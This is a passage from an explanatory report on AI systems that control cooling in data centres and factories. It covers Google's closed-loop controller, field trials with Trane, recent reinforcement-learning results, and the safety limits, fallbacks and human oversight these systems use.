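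Neither figure isolates the effect of removing the operators. Google could have measured that effect by alternating between weeks when operators applied the AI's choices and weeks when the AI applied them itself, but it has published no such comparison. The improvement from 12% to 30% came after the loop had closed, and Gamble and Gao credit it to more training data. Changes in the weather or in the engineers' adjustments might explain part of it. The evidence that closing the loop saved labour is better, because the operators had complained about the work of applying the recommendations.

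Gamble and Gao report no failures. They don't say how often the plant fell back to its conventional rules or operators overrode the AI, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards were needed rarely or constantly. Electronics Cooling noted in 2018 that much of the data from Google's later studies remained unpublished. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) mentions criticism that the 40% claim lacked peer review and reproducibility. It attributes this criticism to *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018), which doesn't contain it. The description is still fair, because Google announced both results in blog posts.

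### Why cooling suits a closed loop

Energy use is quick to measure and close to what Google wants to reduce. On its own it would be a bad target, because a system could minimise it by switching off the cooling. The temperature limits rule that out, and engineers can state them as numbers.

The system can also correct a poor setting five minutes later, usually after wasting only a little energy. But overheating may permanently damage servers, so the limits have to stop the AI well before that happens.

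Lazic and colleagues, who worked at Google, tested a separate system that controlled the fans and water valves on a server floor. The system kept each control within a safe range based on past data and limited how far each could move every 30 seconds. It made random changes within those limits for three hours to learn how the room responded. The researchers then ran it for a day and compared the results with a week under the existing controllers, which were also automatic. The new system was cheaper in three of four combinations of water temperature and server load, but about 12% more expensive when the water was cool and the load light. The researchers estimated that their approach could cut the cost of cooling the server floor by about 9%, but said that a precise figure would require longer experiments.

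A controller using a model trained on a week of old data cost about 7% more to run than one using a model trained on three hours of experiments. The existing controllers had kept conditions so steady that the old data contained little information about the effects of other settings.

### Field trials in other buildings

Luo and colleagues describe trials that provide a fairer test than Google's own figures. DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building-management company, at a university and at a complex of shops, flats and a clinic. The AI and Trane's conventional controller ran the cooling on alternate days for three months at each site. The researchers compared hours with similar weather and demand, and excluded the first two hours after each handover. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Engineers had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the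 savings at an ordinary building might be larger. Like the server-floor test, the trials compared two automatic systems, so they don't show how either would compare with a person.

The limits took a lot of work to write. The AI had to stay within 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the resulting conditions, and the building managers had never had to spell these out so precisely. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted setting, and some were so tight that the conventional controller broke them too. The team found some of these mistakes by looking for settings that the conventional controller had used but the AI was not allowed to choose.

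The AI's early models had a more serious flaw. They often predicted energy use from conditions such as the weather and demand, without using the settings. The predictions were good because the conventional controller had rarely varied the settings, but they couldn't help the AI choose a setting. An ordinary accuracy score would not have revealed this. Engineers discovered it by changing one setting at a time in the model and checking whether the prediction changed as they expected. They improved the models by choosing the inputs more carefully and training only on data from periods when the AI was in control.

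Sensors drifted, stuck at one value or sent impossible readings. Automatic checks caught many of these faults, but the team found others only by watching the AI closely or by investigating why it had lost control of the plant. People therefore still had to monitor the system and diagnose faults after they were removed from the five-minute loop.

The system left AI control automatically if it broke a limit by too much or could find no permitted setting. Either company could also switch the AI off. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to flip a switch before the AI could take over again. Requiring human approval here is sensible because the conventional controller keeps the building cool in the meantime, so waiting loses only some energy savings.

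*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the evidence consists of two live experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger success in a working data centre. The AI learned from existing records instead of experimenting on the plant. The paper reports that in 2,000 hours of tests, the AI saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy without breaking any safety or operating limit. Those 83 or so days are enough to show that the method works, but they may not have included a rare equipment failure or an extreme heatwave.

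Computers that run AI can heat up too quickly for a person to adjust the cooling. Phaidra, a company co-founded by Jim Gao, who worked on both of Google's systems, sells an AI agent for liquid cooling that is meant to respond in seconds instead of minutes. According to Phaidra's product page, *Liquid Cooling Agent*, the agent cut temperature spikes from 5–6°C to about 1°C in tests with NVIDIA, CoreWeave and Applied Digital. To judge this result, buyers would need to know how the tests were run and what the agent was compared with.

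Other projects have yet to show savings in a real plant. Researchers at Penn State reported cuts of up to 25% in cooling energy, but they trained their AI in a virtual data centre (Tkacik, 2026, *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers*). NTT Data and Daikin planned to start a trial of AI-controlled cooling in July 2026 (Telecompaper, *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*). *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, concludes that evidence from real deployments has not kept pace with the algorithms. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) finds a similar gap in the process industries.

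### A controller that did better only in simulation

A test at a research factory in Germany shows why that gap matters. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, compare an AI with fixed rules for running the factory's heating. The AI won easily in a 90-day simulation, then did worse on most measures over three days in the real factory:

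| Measure | Simulation: rules | Simulation: AI | Factory: rules | Factory: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (euro cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (°C) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency | 69.7% | 72.1% | 74.7% | 72.4% |
| CO₂ emissions (grams per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

The engineers had calibrated the simulation with real data, and its energy totals came within about 6% of the factory's over two days, but this was not accurate enough for the AI's advantage to carry over. In both the simulation and the factory, the AI kept switching the heat store between charging and discharging and never used one of the two units that generate heat and electricity together. It also did not exploit changes in electricity prices, partly because it had no forecasts. The test lasted only three days and the two controllers started from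 different conditions, so the small difference in cost may not mean much, though the temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss.

The AI ran stably, and the factory had an automatic fallback to the fixed rules. The fallback triggered only when the temperature in the middle of a storage tank left a permitted range, which was 45°C to 85°C during production. The target for the heat supply was 70°C, so an AI could miss it and cost more than the fixed rules without triggering the fallback. To detect this, the factory would need to keep comparing the AI's results with the old controller's, as the Trane trials did.

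*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes a more gradual route from simulation to live control. After tests on physical equipment, the AI would run in "shadow mode", receiving live data and making decisions that are recorded but not carried out. It would then control a small, non-critical part of the plant under supervision. Shadow mode can expose dangerous or baffling choices at no risk to the servers, but it can't show how much energy the AI would save, because the plant doesn't follow the AI's decisions.
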